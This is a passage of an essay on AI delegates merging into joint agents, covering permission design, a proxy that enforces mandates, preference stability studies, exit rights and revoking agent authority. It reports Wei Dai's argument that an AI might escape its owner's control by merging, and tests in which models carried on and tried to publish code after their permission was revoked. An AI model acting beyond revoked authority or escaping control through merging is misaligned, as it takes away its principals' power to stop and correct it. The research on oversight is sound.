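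*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats correctly recording what the user permits and enforcing it as separate obligations, so a system could perfectly enforce the wrong policy. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a method that turns each extracted rule back into an English sentence, has a model compare it with the original, and refers doubtful rules to a person. This check could catch a mistranslation of Alice's terms, but not her failure to think of her mother. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), nobody has yet reconciled wording that ordinary people can check with wording precise enough for software to enforce.

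*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), named after the Italian civil-law contract by which one person acts for another, concentrates on enforcement. The principal signs a machine-readable mandate that names the agent and the tools it may use, limits what it may enter into each tool, and states any conditions, the mandate's start and end dates, and whether the agent may pass on its authority. A proxy program between the agent and its tools checks every attempted action against the mandate, then permits it, denies it or escalates it to a human. The proxy denies anything the mandate doesn't cover.

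No language model takes part in that decision, so a clever argument can't sway it. The limits use a small, fixed vocabulary. They can require a value to equal something, appear on a list, fall within a numerical range, begin with certain characters, or be present or absent. Racioppi keeps the vocabulary small so that anyone can follow why the proxy decided as it did.

Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no test results. He sets targets, such as logging every action even when parts of the system fail and adding little delay. He also plans to count how many of the first users' needs the vocabulary can express, which would be the most useful figure for anyone drafting merger permissions.

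Alice could use such a system by treating "commit to a merger" as a tool. The proxy could then check that the date falls within the twelve months, the partner's identity is verified, the weight is at least 0.4, the stated gain is at least 10 percent, seven days have passed since the notice, and Carla has signed. It could partly protect the reserved matters by blocking access to the hospital's system and the land registry, though a joint agent that chose Alice's insurer could still affect her treatment. A written duty to give notice matters because, as *Anumati* observes, authentication can establish that an agent may use a service without settling whether it must first tell its principal about a large cost.

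But the proxy would only confirm that someone had entered 15 percent in the right field. It couldn't check whether the forecast was honest, and it would pass Dan's offer and reject the nine households, as the table did. Racioppi writes that constraints "bound *authority*, not *judgment*". A range or a list can't express whether an offer is fair, whether the joint agent would be loyal to Alice, or whether she foresaw a particular feature. At best, such a system can escalate those questions to Carla, and Alice should probably require that for every deep merger.

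Mandato also doesn't yet cover joint agents, which would always have more than one principal. Racioppi notes that it handles only a single authority, and leaves open what happens when one agent acts under mandates from several organizations whose limits may conflict. But one of his rules would help. An agent can't pass on broader authority than it has, and any step that needs human confirmation still needs it after the authority is passed on. If Alice's delegate gave the joint agent its authority on these terms, her limits would still apply to any later merger.

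### Who decides that the trigger has occurred?

Alice's trigger, three days without an answer, depends partly on how and when her delegate writes to her, even though it looks easy for software to check. If the delegate puts the question at the bottom of a long message, or sends it to a phone that is locked in a hospital cupboard, three days will pass without an answer. The delegate needn't intend this. If a merger is available and nobody is objecting, it has little reason to try a second number.

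Triggers vary in how much judgment it takes to apply them. A date takes none, and a court order only requires someone to confirm that it is genuine. "When I can no longer manage my affairs" requires a professional opinion. "When a merger is clearly good for me" isn't a usable trigger, because whoever applies it makes the whole decision.

Yan's study included a test that bears on whether a delegate should make such judgments. A language model sorted ten clear-cut and ten difficult software tools by what they do, ten times each. It never changed its labels for the clear-cut tools, but it gave five of the difficult ones different action labels on different runs. In a simulation of rules that each forbade one kind of action, the model's labels let through 14 percent of the tools that the rules should have stopped. Referring low-confidence cases to a person reduced this only to 11 percent, because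 the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan deliberately included difficult tools, so this isn't a general error rate, but most arguments about triggers will be over difficult cases.

Small error rates matter more when checks are frequent. If a delegate checks every day whether Alice has lost capacity, and wrongly concludes that she has on one day in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.999^{365}$, or about 31 percent. Requiring a second checker with the same error rate to agree would reduce this to less than one in two thousand, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Two copies of the same model would probably both accept the same forged hospital letter.

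Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a purely theoretical work, that a trigger is never enough for a personal assistant to act. The assistant should also weigh the situation, its authority and its own uncertainty, and may decide to ask, wait or do nothing. That is sensible for a merger as long as the delegate uses this discretion only to hold back. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues similarly argue that the limits of permissions in general must not depend on the AI's own interpretation.

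Other people's agents can also cause a trigger event. Suppose Alice had written "if most of my street has merged". The joint agent seeking her savings could recruit her neighbours first, perhaps on generous terms, which would bring her permission into effect. She would do better to choose an event that no possible partner can cause, and to have someone without a stake in the merger confirm it. Her doctor could certify that she is too ill to answer, while Carla separately judged the offer. Outside confirmation takes time, as the Dutch psychiatric directives showed, but the seven days' notice already allows for some delay.

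## How well do earlier choices predict later wishes?

A doctor can confirm that Alice is too ill to answer, and Carla can check an offer against Alice's list, but neither can tell whether Alice would write the same list today. No study found so far has asked people about mergers at two times. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have asked patients what care they would want and asked them again later.

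### Patients who changed their answers

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies of 5,711 patients, many of whom had advanced cancer or heart failure. Some studies asked about goals, such as living longer or having less pain, and others about preferences, such as whether to accept a ventilator or where to die. In 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their answer at least once. In the 15 studies of good quality, the share of patients who changed their answer was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment.

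The way the reviewers counted raises these figures. A patient who answered seven times and wavered once counted as having changed, and where a study gave several figures, the reviewers used the highest. Suppose a patient leans against a ventilator and says so four times out of five, at random, without ever really changing her mind. If a researcher asks her twice, the chance of two different answers is 32 percent. If he asks five times, the chance that the answers don't all match is 67 percent. Yet a form that recorded her usual answer would agree with what she says on any given day 80 percent of the time, however often he asks. (There is an error in the other direction too, since a few studies counted patients who dropped out as unchanged.)

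Patients who change their minds may drift away from their earlier wishes or go back and forth. If they drift, an old permission is a worse guide than a recent one. If they go back and forth, a refusal on a single night is weak evidence of what someone wants, which is a reason to have Alice repeat hers two days later. Murali and colleagues found no link between the length of a study and the share of patients who changed their wishes. This is slight evidence against drift, but the regression covered only 15 studies, and they describe it as exploratory. They also mention a study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every twelve hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and mood. Another study asked patients about their goals only twice in six years, and fewer than a quarter changed them.

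These patients' wishes changed mostly with their health, their emotional state and how well they understood their outlook. In a trial of people with heart failure, those with a mistaken idea of their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. Alice may have nothing comparable going on when she refuses a merger, so her wishes about money and privacy could well be steadier than a dying patient's wishes about ventilators, though this is a guess. Talking patients through their future care between assessments made no clear difference to how often their wishes changed, so asking Alice to reconfirm every three months would catch a change of mind but probably wouldn't prevent one.

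### People who said they hadn't changed

Healthier people who already have advance directives look much steadier. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed 5,726 of them in the Netherlands between 2005 and 2011 for *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*. They recruited through two associations with nearly opposite outlooks, one that campaigns for a self-chosen end of life and a Christian one that supplies a "wish-to-live" statement. Every eighteen months, those who had experienced an event such as an illness, a bereavement or the birth of a grandchild said whether it had changed their views on the end of life. In every round, about 97 or 98 percent in both groups said their views were the same or stronger.

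This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from the 25 studies, because nobody checked what these people said against their earlier statements. Someone whose view has changed gradually may sincerely report that she has always held her current one. Van Wijmen and colleagues accept that their method may overstate stability. They also had no data on what their respondents wanted when they were dying, and they cite another study in which 37 percent of patients changed their resuscitation instructions near the end of life. In each period, between 6 and 10 percent of the right-to-die members altered their directive or wrote a new one, although some may have been replacing an old form with the association's latest version.

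The participants were also unusually committed. Only about 7 percent of the Dutch population had a directive, and everyone in the study had joined an association that supplies them. Any lesson for mergers applies to someone who seeks out a permission form and argues about it with friends, and we can infer little from it about someone who ticked a box while setting up a delegate.

### Are values steadier than choices?

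Dworkin's case for the earlier decision relies on convictions, so it matters whether people's broad values are more stable than their particular choices. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (Etkind, Lovell and colleagues, 2020) reports on 82 frail people in south London, with a median age of 84, who had recently been acutely ill. They rated the importance of six aims from 0 to 4, three times over six months. For each of five aims (quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting those close to them and staying out of hospital), between 80 and 86 percent of people never changed their rating by more than a point. For the sixth, living longer, the figure was 61 percent.

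The same people also named the one aim that mattered most to them, and 82 percent of them changed that answer at least once. They still cared about nearly everything on the list, but the order kept changing. This is a problem for a deep merger because a utility function has to record more than the fact that Alice cares about both her privacy and her income. It also has to fix how much of one she would give up for the other, and a joint agent would go on applying that rate for years. Some of the reversals in London were probably harmless, because a person who finds two aims almost equally important loses little when either comes first. But when a joint agent maximizes a fixed sum, a small change in the weights can greatly change the outcome. With the thirteen cakes, moving a weight from 0.51 to 0.49 changed who got all of them.

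A Swedish study suggests looking at reasons as well as rankings. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different*, gave 52 older people a pack of 37 cards with statements such as "Not being short of breath". Each person ranked the ten that would matter most at the end of life, then did it again between five and a half and twelve months later. The median participant kept six of the ten. (Someone who picked cards at random both times would keep fewer than three.)

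The researchers then studied how twelve of the participants explained their choices, and found that the explanations changed less than the rankings. One participant left out the card about being free of pain the first time, reasoning that a trusted doctor would take care of pain anyway. Months later, the same person ranked freedom from pain third, for much the same reasons. Another dropped the card about funeral arrangements because they had since been made. Anyone who saw only the two lists would have thought both participants had changed their minds.

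By contrast, Murali and colleagues found that patients' goals were no steadier than their specific preferences. The disagreement may be partly about words. Their review counts whether to put a longer life ahead of a comfortable one as a goal, but this is a choice between two things that most people value, much like the London question about what matters most. Research on values is also limited. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found 39 original studies of older people, which measured preferences in 48 ways. Of these, 26 concerned particular treatments and only four concerned general goals. Few participants were over 80.

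If reasons do last longer than rankings, Alice should write a reason beside each term of her permission. Carla can't tell from "Minimum weight 0.4" whether Alice would accept the nine households. If Alice had written "Minimum weight 0.4, because I don't want to be outvoted on anything that affects my family", Carla would have known that Alice might refuse them for that reason, and would have had grounds to query Dan's plan for the mother's rent.

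### Foreseeing one's own change

Alice could allow for changes of mind if she could predict them, but the frail Londoners often couldn't predict theirs. Some told interviewers that their priorities would stay the same and then gave different answers on the questionnaires, while others expected to change and didn't.

The best-known evidence about healthy people is *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson. More than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 took part. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported, in their personality, their values and their favourite food and music. In a separate test, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band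 perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

There are several objections to this. The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed, and they were different people from the ones making predictions. Predicting no change can also be reasonable. Suppose that over ten years a woman's taste for risk is equally likely to rise or fall by two points. Her best single guess is that it will stay the same, so she can predict no change while knowing that it will change by two points. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, since a person who knows her taste may change in either direction should offer less for the distant ticket. But the money was hypothetical, and a band that was famous ten years ago may have got worse.

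People may or may not be overconfident, but even a sensible forecast of "no change" can turn out badly wrong. The risk is greater with a permanent merger, which leaves decades for wishes to change, than with a twelve-month permission like Alice's.

### Paying to be bound

Some people expect to waver and accept restrictions to guard against it. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered 710 customers a new savings account. Customers who opened one couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or a balance of their own choosing. The account paid no extra interest, so its only benefit was the restriction, yet 202 customers (28 percent) opened one. After a year, the savings of everyone who had received the offer, including those who declined it, had grown by about 81 percentage points more than those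 of a control group.

In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John tested a stricter contract, also in the Philippines. Customers committed themselves to regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. On average the contract raised savings about four times as much as a simple limit on withdrawals did, but 55 percent of buyers defaulted. John's data best support the explanation that buyers chose penalties too small to keep them going. People who understood their own lack of self-control were less likely to buy, apparently because they saw that the contract was too weak for them.

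Many of John's customers, then, were right that they needed to bind themselves but misjudged how strongly. Alice could make a similar mistake by promising Bob a payment that is too small to stop her from withdrawing but still costs her money. The comparison is limited, because a saver who stops paying in has usually given way to a more pressing use for the money and still wishes she had saved, while Alice might withdraw because she has learned something about Bob. In that case the payment only needs to cover his costs, and it shouldn't stop her from withdrawing.

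These experiments also show how many people accept binding when they get an actual offer. More than three-quarters of the patients with bipolar disorder who answered the British survey liked the idea of a plan that would hold against their later refusal. In a third Philippine experiment, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account whose contents they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later, and 11 percent signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who didn't, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year. The groups are too different for a strict comparison, because people who have repeatedly lost control have far more reason to want binding than a bank customer or a person with an AI delegate.

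### Relatives, statistics and a trained chatbot

When Alice can't answer, the alternative to relying on her two-year-old permission, however unreliable, is for someone else to guess what she wants. In medicine, a relative usually makes that guess. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and their relatives or other chosen representatives tried to predict the answers. They were right 68 percent of the time, and did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already talked about treatment.

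We can't tell from the studies of changing preferences whether an old form does better than that, because most of them report how many patients ever changed their answers rather than how often the first answer matched a later one. Patients' inconsistency also limits how accurate any guess can be. If a patient gives her usual answer only four times in five, nobody can predict her answer on a particular day with much more than 80% accuracy.

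The same researchers later suggested predicting a patient's choice from what most people like her want, and found that even a simple version predicted choices about as well as relatives did. In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and past decisions. They argued that such a model was feasible and worth building, but did not test one.

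*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025), a small workshop study, comes closer to a test. Fifteen people in Singapore, all over 40, trained a prototype built on the language model GPT-4o to represent them. Each participant entered some values and then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each scenario, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, saw the program's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their latest answers then went into the program's instructions for the next round.

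Participants agreed with the program in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 percent), but this overstates how well it predicted their choices. In nine of those cases, the program had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person changed their mind after reading its reasons. The program matched people's first choices 56 times, or about 75 percent. Guessing the group's more common answer to each scenario, without knowing anything about the individual, would have been right 53 times. With 15 people and one afternoon's training, the difference of three is very weak evidence for or against the program predicting better than such guesses.

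The nine reversals matter more for mergers. One participant said the program gave her words for what she was feeling. It may have helped her express a feeling she already had, or it may have influenced what she felt, and she may not be able to tell which. Others in the group found the program too agreeable. If Alice's delegate explains every evening why a merger would suit her, her later agreement will be poor evidence that the delegate predicted her wishes correctly. The delegate should record its prediction before it says anything to her.

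Relatives aren't always better, as one participant's experience showed. His mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. Another participant, whose refusal the program had once got wrong, said her confidence in it would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it. Alice can test her delegate while she is well. Each spring it could predict her answers to twenty imaginary offers, and she could then answer them herself and count the mistakes. Her permission could require a minimum score before the delegate may use its estimate of her wishes at all, though a good score on routine offers wouldn't guarantee a good guess about an unusual one.

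### Advisors, coaches and delegates

Even if a delegate knows exactly what its principal wants, we still have to ask whether she does better when it acts for her or when it advises her. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people in groups of three. Each group played three bargaining games with coloured chips. The researchers assigned each player her own secret values for the colours. On her turn, a player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. After nine turns, each player kept whatever value she had gained, which earned her an average bonus of $4.50.

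In each game, players could use one kind of AI help, and they chose each turn whether to use it. An advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't change or veto it. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three. In simulations it had bargained better than people do, but the researchers didn't tell the players this.

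Groups with access to a delegate gained the most, about 62 percent of the maximum that perfect trading could have produced. Groups without AI gained 54 percent. Advisors added less than one percentage point to that baseline, and coaches added between two and three. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for the three comparisons made (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, although it recruited and paid people in the same way.

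The advantage seems to have come from the delegates' offers, which were larger and more lopsided swaps than people usually propose and left both sides better off. Advisors also recommended offers, but players edited about 30 percent of them before sending them. Players who never let the delegate make an offer did slightly better on average than those who did, probably because they received good offers from the others' delegates. That difference could easily be chance, but it is slight evidence against the fear that people who decline to delegate must lose out when those around them do.

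Afterwards, 44 percent of the players said they would choose the advisor if they played again, 21 percent wanted no AI, 19 percent chose the delegate and 15 percent the coach. Many who liked the advisor mentioned keeping control. Yan's rule-writers, who mostly told their agent to "ask", had a similar preference. So people offered a merger form may well choose the version that consults them even if it earns them less. The experiment doesn't show that they would be wrong to. The researchers assigned the players their values, so a delegate couldn't misunderstand those values and they couldn't change during the game. Each player could also take the next turn herself. Alice, by contrast, would be handing over a lasting decision about wishes that she may have described badly and that may have changed since.

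Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window as one way to make delegation more acceptable. The delegate would announce its move and carry it out unless the person stopped it in time, much like the seven days' notice in Alice's permission. They didn't test this, so it is unclear whether players would have let the good offers through or vetoed the lopsided swaps that produced the gains.

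## Can a merger work if a principal may withdraw?

Bob will want to know what Alice can do after the veto window closes. If she can still switch off or alter the merged agent, she has power over an agent that also looks after his affairs.

Wei Dai raised a version of this doubt in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, about merging an AI whose owner can stop or alter it and any successor it creates with an AI that isn't controlled in the same way. Presumably, his reason was that if the owner's control carried over to the joint agent, the other side would have handed everything to an agent that a stranger could shut down. If the control lapsed, the first AI would have escaped its owner by merging, which a controllable AI shouldn't do.

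Dai was mainly concerned about competition among AIs. If merging is as useful as he thinks, designers who keep their AIs under human control put them at a disadvantage, and this made him pessimistic about some approaches to AI safety. Later reviewers of the post called the point important, and one had often used it in arguments about how suddenly AI might become powerful.

The argument is weaker for personal delegates. Alice and Bob can each switch off their own delegate, so the joint agent could answer to both of them in the same way. That meets Dai's condition, but the difficulty remains. If either of them can switch off the joint agent alone, either can threaten to do so. If both must agree, Alice no longer has the control she had over her delegate.

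A better reply is that Alice needs a way out more than she needs control. Under American partnership law, a partner can leave at almost any time, though she may owe damages if she had agreed to stay, and the others can usually carry on the business. People still form partnerships under these rules. Alice could likewise have the right to take her share and leave, but not to shut down the agent that serves Bob. Whether Bob can accept this depends on how often a partner is likely to want to leave, and a theorem suggests that well-designed mergers will often produce partners who do.

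### Paying whoever predicted better

Dai's joint agent maximizes a fixed average of two utility functions. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that this is the wrong aim when the principals disagree about the facts. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

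A robot that always cuts the cake in half gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Both would prefer a rule that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. This rule is a bet that each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can't follow it. Whatever the colour, that robot gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below a third, cuts the cake in half if her weight is between a third and two thirds, and gives her everything if it is above two thirds.

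The theorem describes every joint policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would look better to one principal without looking worse to the other. At each step, such an agent picks the action $a$ that maximizes

$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[U_A \mid o, a] \;+\; w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[U_B \mid o, a].$$

Here $o$ is everything the agent has observed so far, and $w_A$ is the weight Alice agreed to at the start. $P_A(o)$ is the probability her initial beliefs assigned to those observations, given what the agent did. $E_A[U_A \mid o, a]$ is the utility she would expect from action $a$ if she knew $o$. Her working weight is therefore $w_A P_A(o)$, her original weight multiplied by how well her beliefs predicted the observations.

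In the proof, the agent can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected payoffs it can achieve form a convex shape. Every point on the outer edge of that shape maximizes some weighted sum of the two payoffs. Critch and Russell then show that the agent acts as if a coin, weighted $w_A$ to $w_B$, had decided whether the world works as Alice believes or as Bob believes. As evidence comes in, the agent updates the odds on the coin by Bayes' rule and uses the new odds as its weights. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they always assign the evidence the same probability, so the weights stay fixed.

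Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the city council will approve a tram line, while Bob thinks there is a 10 percent chance. If the council approves it, their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. A no vote would make the ratio 9 to 1 in Bob's favour. A second event that favoured the same person as strongly would make it 81 to 1. Small disagreements also add up. If ten events happen that one of them had put at 60 percent and the other at 50 percent, the ratio is $1.2^{10}$, or about 6 to 1. Alice's written minimum weight of 0.4 would rule out nearly all of these shifts, since it allows a ratio of at most 1.5 to 1.

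The theorem also assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and that neither wants to revise their own belief as a result. But people often should revise their beliefs. If Alice finds out that Bob, who follows local politics, puts the tram's chances at 10 percent, she has a reason to lower her own estimate of 90 percent. Critch and Russell suggest that future systems should help principals share information before they settle into a lasting disagreement.

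### Regret in a good bargain

The betting rule looks good to both principals until the vote. In an invented example, each principal gets 50 with a separate delegate. In the merger, whoever the vote favours gets 90 and the other gets 30. (This bet is less extreme than it could be, since weights of 9 to 1 would give the winner all 120 if value could move freely between them.) Before the vote, each expects 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84.

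The council votes no, and Alice now gets 30. She would have 50 on her own, so she wants to leave. Nothing has gone wrong with the joint agent, and Bob hasn't deceived her. If she can leave for free and the merger then dissolves, both go back to 50. Bob would have done the same if the vote had gone the other way. Both can foresee this when they sign, so as long as they make no new deal after the vote, a bet with free exit is worth 50 to each of them rather than 84, the same as not merging.

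An exit charge changes this. If Alice has to pay Bob more than 20 to leave, she ends up with less than the 30 she gets by staying, so she stays. But the charge shouldn't exceed 40, because Bob would then get more if she left (50 plus the charge) than if she stayed (90), and he would gain by making the joint agent so unpleasant for her that she leaves.

Critch and Russell mention the problem only briefly. They expect that making such bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, provided the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets settle. They leave for future work the case where principals keep some control after the agent exists, which is Alice's case. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) pointed out that parties who find a shared machine unattractive will fall back on separate, competing ones. He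 was writing about the decision to build the machine, but the same choice comes up whenever a party is free to leave.

So a wish to leave doesn't show that the bargain was bad or that Alice misunderstood it. When she signed, she could have known that she might later want to leave. The chance was one in ten by her reckoning and nine in ten by Bob's. Her consent is much better if her delegate showed her the possible outcome of 30 as well as the expected value of 84, because the 30 was what she most needed to think about.

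A more basic doubt is whether the bargain was good. Alice and Bob together expect 168, but the merger never produces more than 120, so at least one of them is badly wrong about the tram. In 2014 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed that a trade should count as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single set of beliefs could justify all their preferences. By this test the merger is better than staying separate, because anyone who put the probability of the tram at between one third and two thirds would expect both of them to gain. But no single belief would make both prefer the bet to a merger that gives each of them 60, because the bet only redistributes the value that the merger creates. A delegate that is loyal to Alice might well decline the bet for her, particularly if it suspects that she is overconfident.

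### Powers that the law makes irrevocable

Bob may want more than a charge, and ask that Alice have no power to leave. Ordinary agency law doesn't allow this, since a principal can dismiss her agent even in breach of contract. DeMott's *Irrevocable Proxies* (2008) explains that American courts have long recognized other, more durable powers that let one person affect another's legal position without being her agent. Her main example is the irrevocable proxy, which lets someone vote shares that belong to another person. If the law let Bob hold Alice to the merger in this way, whatever acted on that power would no longer be her agent in the legal sense, and calling it her delegate would be misleading.

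Another example is a power given as security. In outline, the *Restatement* describes it as a power that someone holds for his own benefit or a third person's, to protect a property right or make sure someone performs a duty other than those a principal owes an agent anyway. The usual case is a lender's power to sell the borrower's house. Such a power normally survives the borrower's loss of capacity and any attempt to revoke it. It ends when she has paid the debt, when using it becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up.

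In *Hawkins v. Daniel* (Laster, 2022), Delaware's Court of Chancery had to decide whether an irrevocable proxy still binds shares after they are sold. In 1997 Joseph Pike, who ran a venture to sell the abortion pill RU-486, had to give up control after his partners learned that he had pleaded guilty to forgery. He gave three investors an irrevocable proxy to vote all 100 shares of the company at the top of the venture. More than twenty years later, a partnership owned 75 of those shares and was winding up. Sharon Hawkins, who owned 88 percent of the partnership, wanted a ruling that it could sell the shares free of the proxy. Bradley Daniel, one of the three investors, argued that the proxy would bind any buyer.

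Laster ruled for Hawkins. Delaware lets a shareholder make a proxy irrevocable only if the document says so, and only while the holder has "an interest sufficient in law to support an irrevocable power". The court reads such documents strictly and resolves any doubt against the holder, because an owner who can't end the arrangement can't correct it when the holder's interests diverge from hers. Laster also separated three questions that Daniel had treated as one: whether the giver can revoke the power, how long it lasts, and whether it binds the next owner. Pike's proxy addressed only the first two. Daniel appealed, objecting among other things that the judge had relied on a *Restatement* from almost a decade after the proxy. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Daniel v. Hawkins* (Valihura, 2023).

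Would Bob's reliance on Alice count as a sufficient interest? Daniel made a related argument, that the investors had relied on the proxy and still did. According to its text, Pike gave it to induce them to lend him money and take on other obligations. Laster answered that they had performed all those obligations long ago. That answer concerns whether the proxy bound later owners, so it doesn't settle what interest is enough to make a power irrevocable in the first place. In *Haft v. Haft* (1995), another Delaware judge accepted a chief executive's interest in running the company as sufficient. California law lists the interests that count, and Laster noted that Pike's proxy matched none of them, although the parties had argued the case under Delaware law.

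Bob's position before the commit point looks weak on these tests. He has spent 30 and revealed what he wants, which may give him a claim for money, but he owns nothing that a power over Alice's savings would protect. Alice could give him such an interest by putting 30 in a deposit that he may draw on if she withdraws. That would be close to a power given as security, but it would secure the payment and not the merger, which she could still refuse. Bob's position is stronger after the commit point, because his savings are then in a common pool and a power to manage the pool protects his property in it. But that interest would probably last only until he got his share back.

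Recent Delaware cases suggest that Bob would have to draft carefully. In January 2025, according to Young Conaway's *Delaware Corporate Updates January 2025* (2025), the Court of Chancery applied a "presumption against disenfranchisement" and held that a proxy in a voting agreement was revocable, although the agreement required the other party's written assent to waive its terms. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Guidance on Drafting Proxies Under Delaware Law* (2023) warns that courts read proxies narrowly, and that people who put them in loan documents should spell out their full scope. These disputes are between investors with lawyers, and a court would probably be at least as protective of someone who had agreed to a standard form on her phone.

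### Stopping an agent that is already at work

A right to withdraw is of little use if the merger goes through anyway. An agent often checks an approval, prepares the work and acts later, when the approval may no longer hold. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 security flaws, since fixed, in three AI agent products. In 12 of them the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in the other five the approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed.

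His remedy is to check authority again at the commit point. A single live approval must cover this exact act, the facts that approval relied on must still hold, and any earlier steps must be complete. Suppose Alice approves Bob's offer in March at a weight of 0.5. In April he revises it to 0.4, and she approves that too but then withdraws the second approval. A program that checked the approval and the offer separately might find a live approval (March's) and a current offer (April's) and go ahead on terms she has rejected. Santos-Grueiro's scheme stops the merger because the March approval doesn't cover the April offer.

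He also tested whether AI models would notice a withdrawal. He told five models that they needed current approval. When notice of the withdrawal reached them in time, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made almost no unauthorized changes, while Qwen and Gemma did less well. When nobody told them, all five usually finished the task without authority, even when they could have found out by checking. In a set of programming tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish code after somebody had revoked their permission without telling them. A service that checked only the code accepted all 12 attempts, and one that checked permission accepted none. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agents then published to a test site for which they had separate permission, as their instructions allowed.

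Alice's safeguard should therefore sit with whoever holds her assets, such as her bank, because her delegate might not check whether her permission is still current. The bank can refuse a transfer unless her permission is current at that moment. In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, this check added less than a millisecond on average, so speed is no reason to omit it. But it works only if every way of moving her assets goes through it, and it can't take back what her delegate has already told Bob's delegate.

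Leaving after the merger is harder, because a joint agent will have work under way in many places. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show why it isn't enough to cancel the task, revoke the agent's credentials and check that the program has stopped. Suppose the joint agent has asked another company's agent to reserve a delivery slot and has left a message telling it to confirm. After Alice takes all three steps, the message is still in the other company's queue, and the purchase can go through an hour later. Common protocols for AI agents treat cancellation as a request, which a remote system may not be able to carry out in time.

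Shutting down everything that relied on Alice's authority would be the opposite mistake, because Bob may have authorized some of the same work. Zhu and Wang's protocol records which combinations of principals are enough to authorize each piece of work. When Alice withdraws, work that needed both of them has to stop. Work that Bob could authorize alone may continue, but only after the system formally transfers it to his authority, so that it no longer depends on hers. Each outside service also has to block new acts in her name and account for messages in transit. The system can then report that her authority has ended, that some of it is still active, or that its status is unknown. It never treats a timeout as confirmation that her authority has ended.

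In their test suite, cancelling the task alone still let a late act through, but the barriers blocked it. All 17 results came out as expected, though the tests involved no real outside companies. A service that can't report its own state can never get a clean result, and there are likely to be many such services. The barriers also don't undo anything the joint agent did before they went up.

Counterparties also need to know of a withdrawal, since the law may protect those who deal in good faith with an agent whose authority has ended. Messaging each of them is slow, and Alice may not know who they are. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. Before dealing with an agent, a counterparty would check its credentials against the registry and refuse if they weren't valid. Anyone who checked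 would then learn of a withdrawal. Any copy an agent made of itself would need its own entry, with no more authority than the original. Blycha and colleagues concede that this wouldn't prevent someone from running an unregistered copy on outside hardware, though it would limit what the copy could obtain from registered agents. They list testing the scheme among their open questions.

### Ways out, compared

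The table compares designs using the tram vote. It assumes that the council votes no, that Alice and Bob can transfer value to each other without loss, and that merging half of their affairs brings half of the gain.

| Design | Alice after the vote | Bob after the vote | What each expected before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Even split, free exit | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bet, free exit, no new deal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
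| Bet, free exit, then a new deal | 50 | 70 | 68 |
| Bet, exit charge of 25 | 30 | 90 | 84 |
| Bet on half their affairs, exit charge of 15 | 40 | 70 | 67 |

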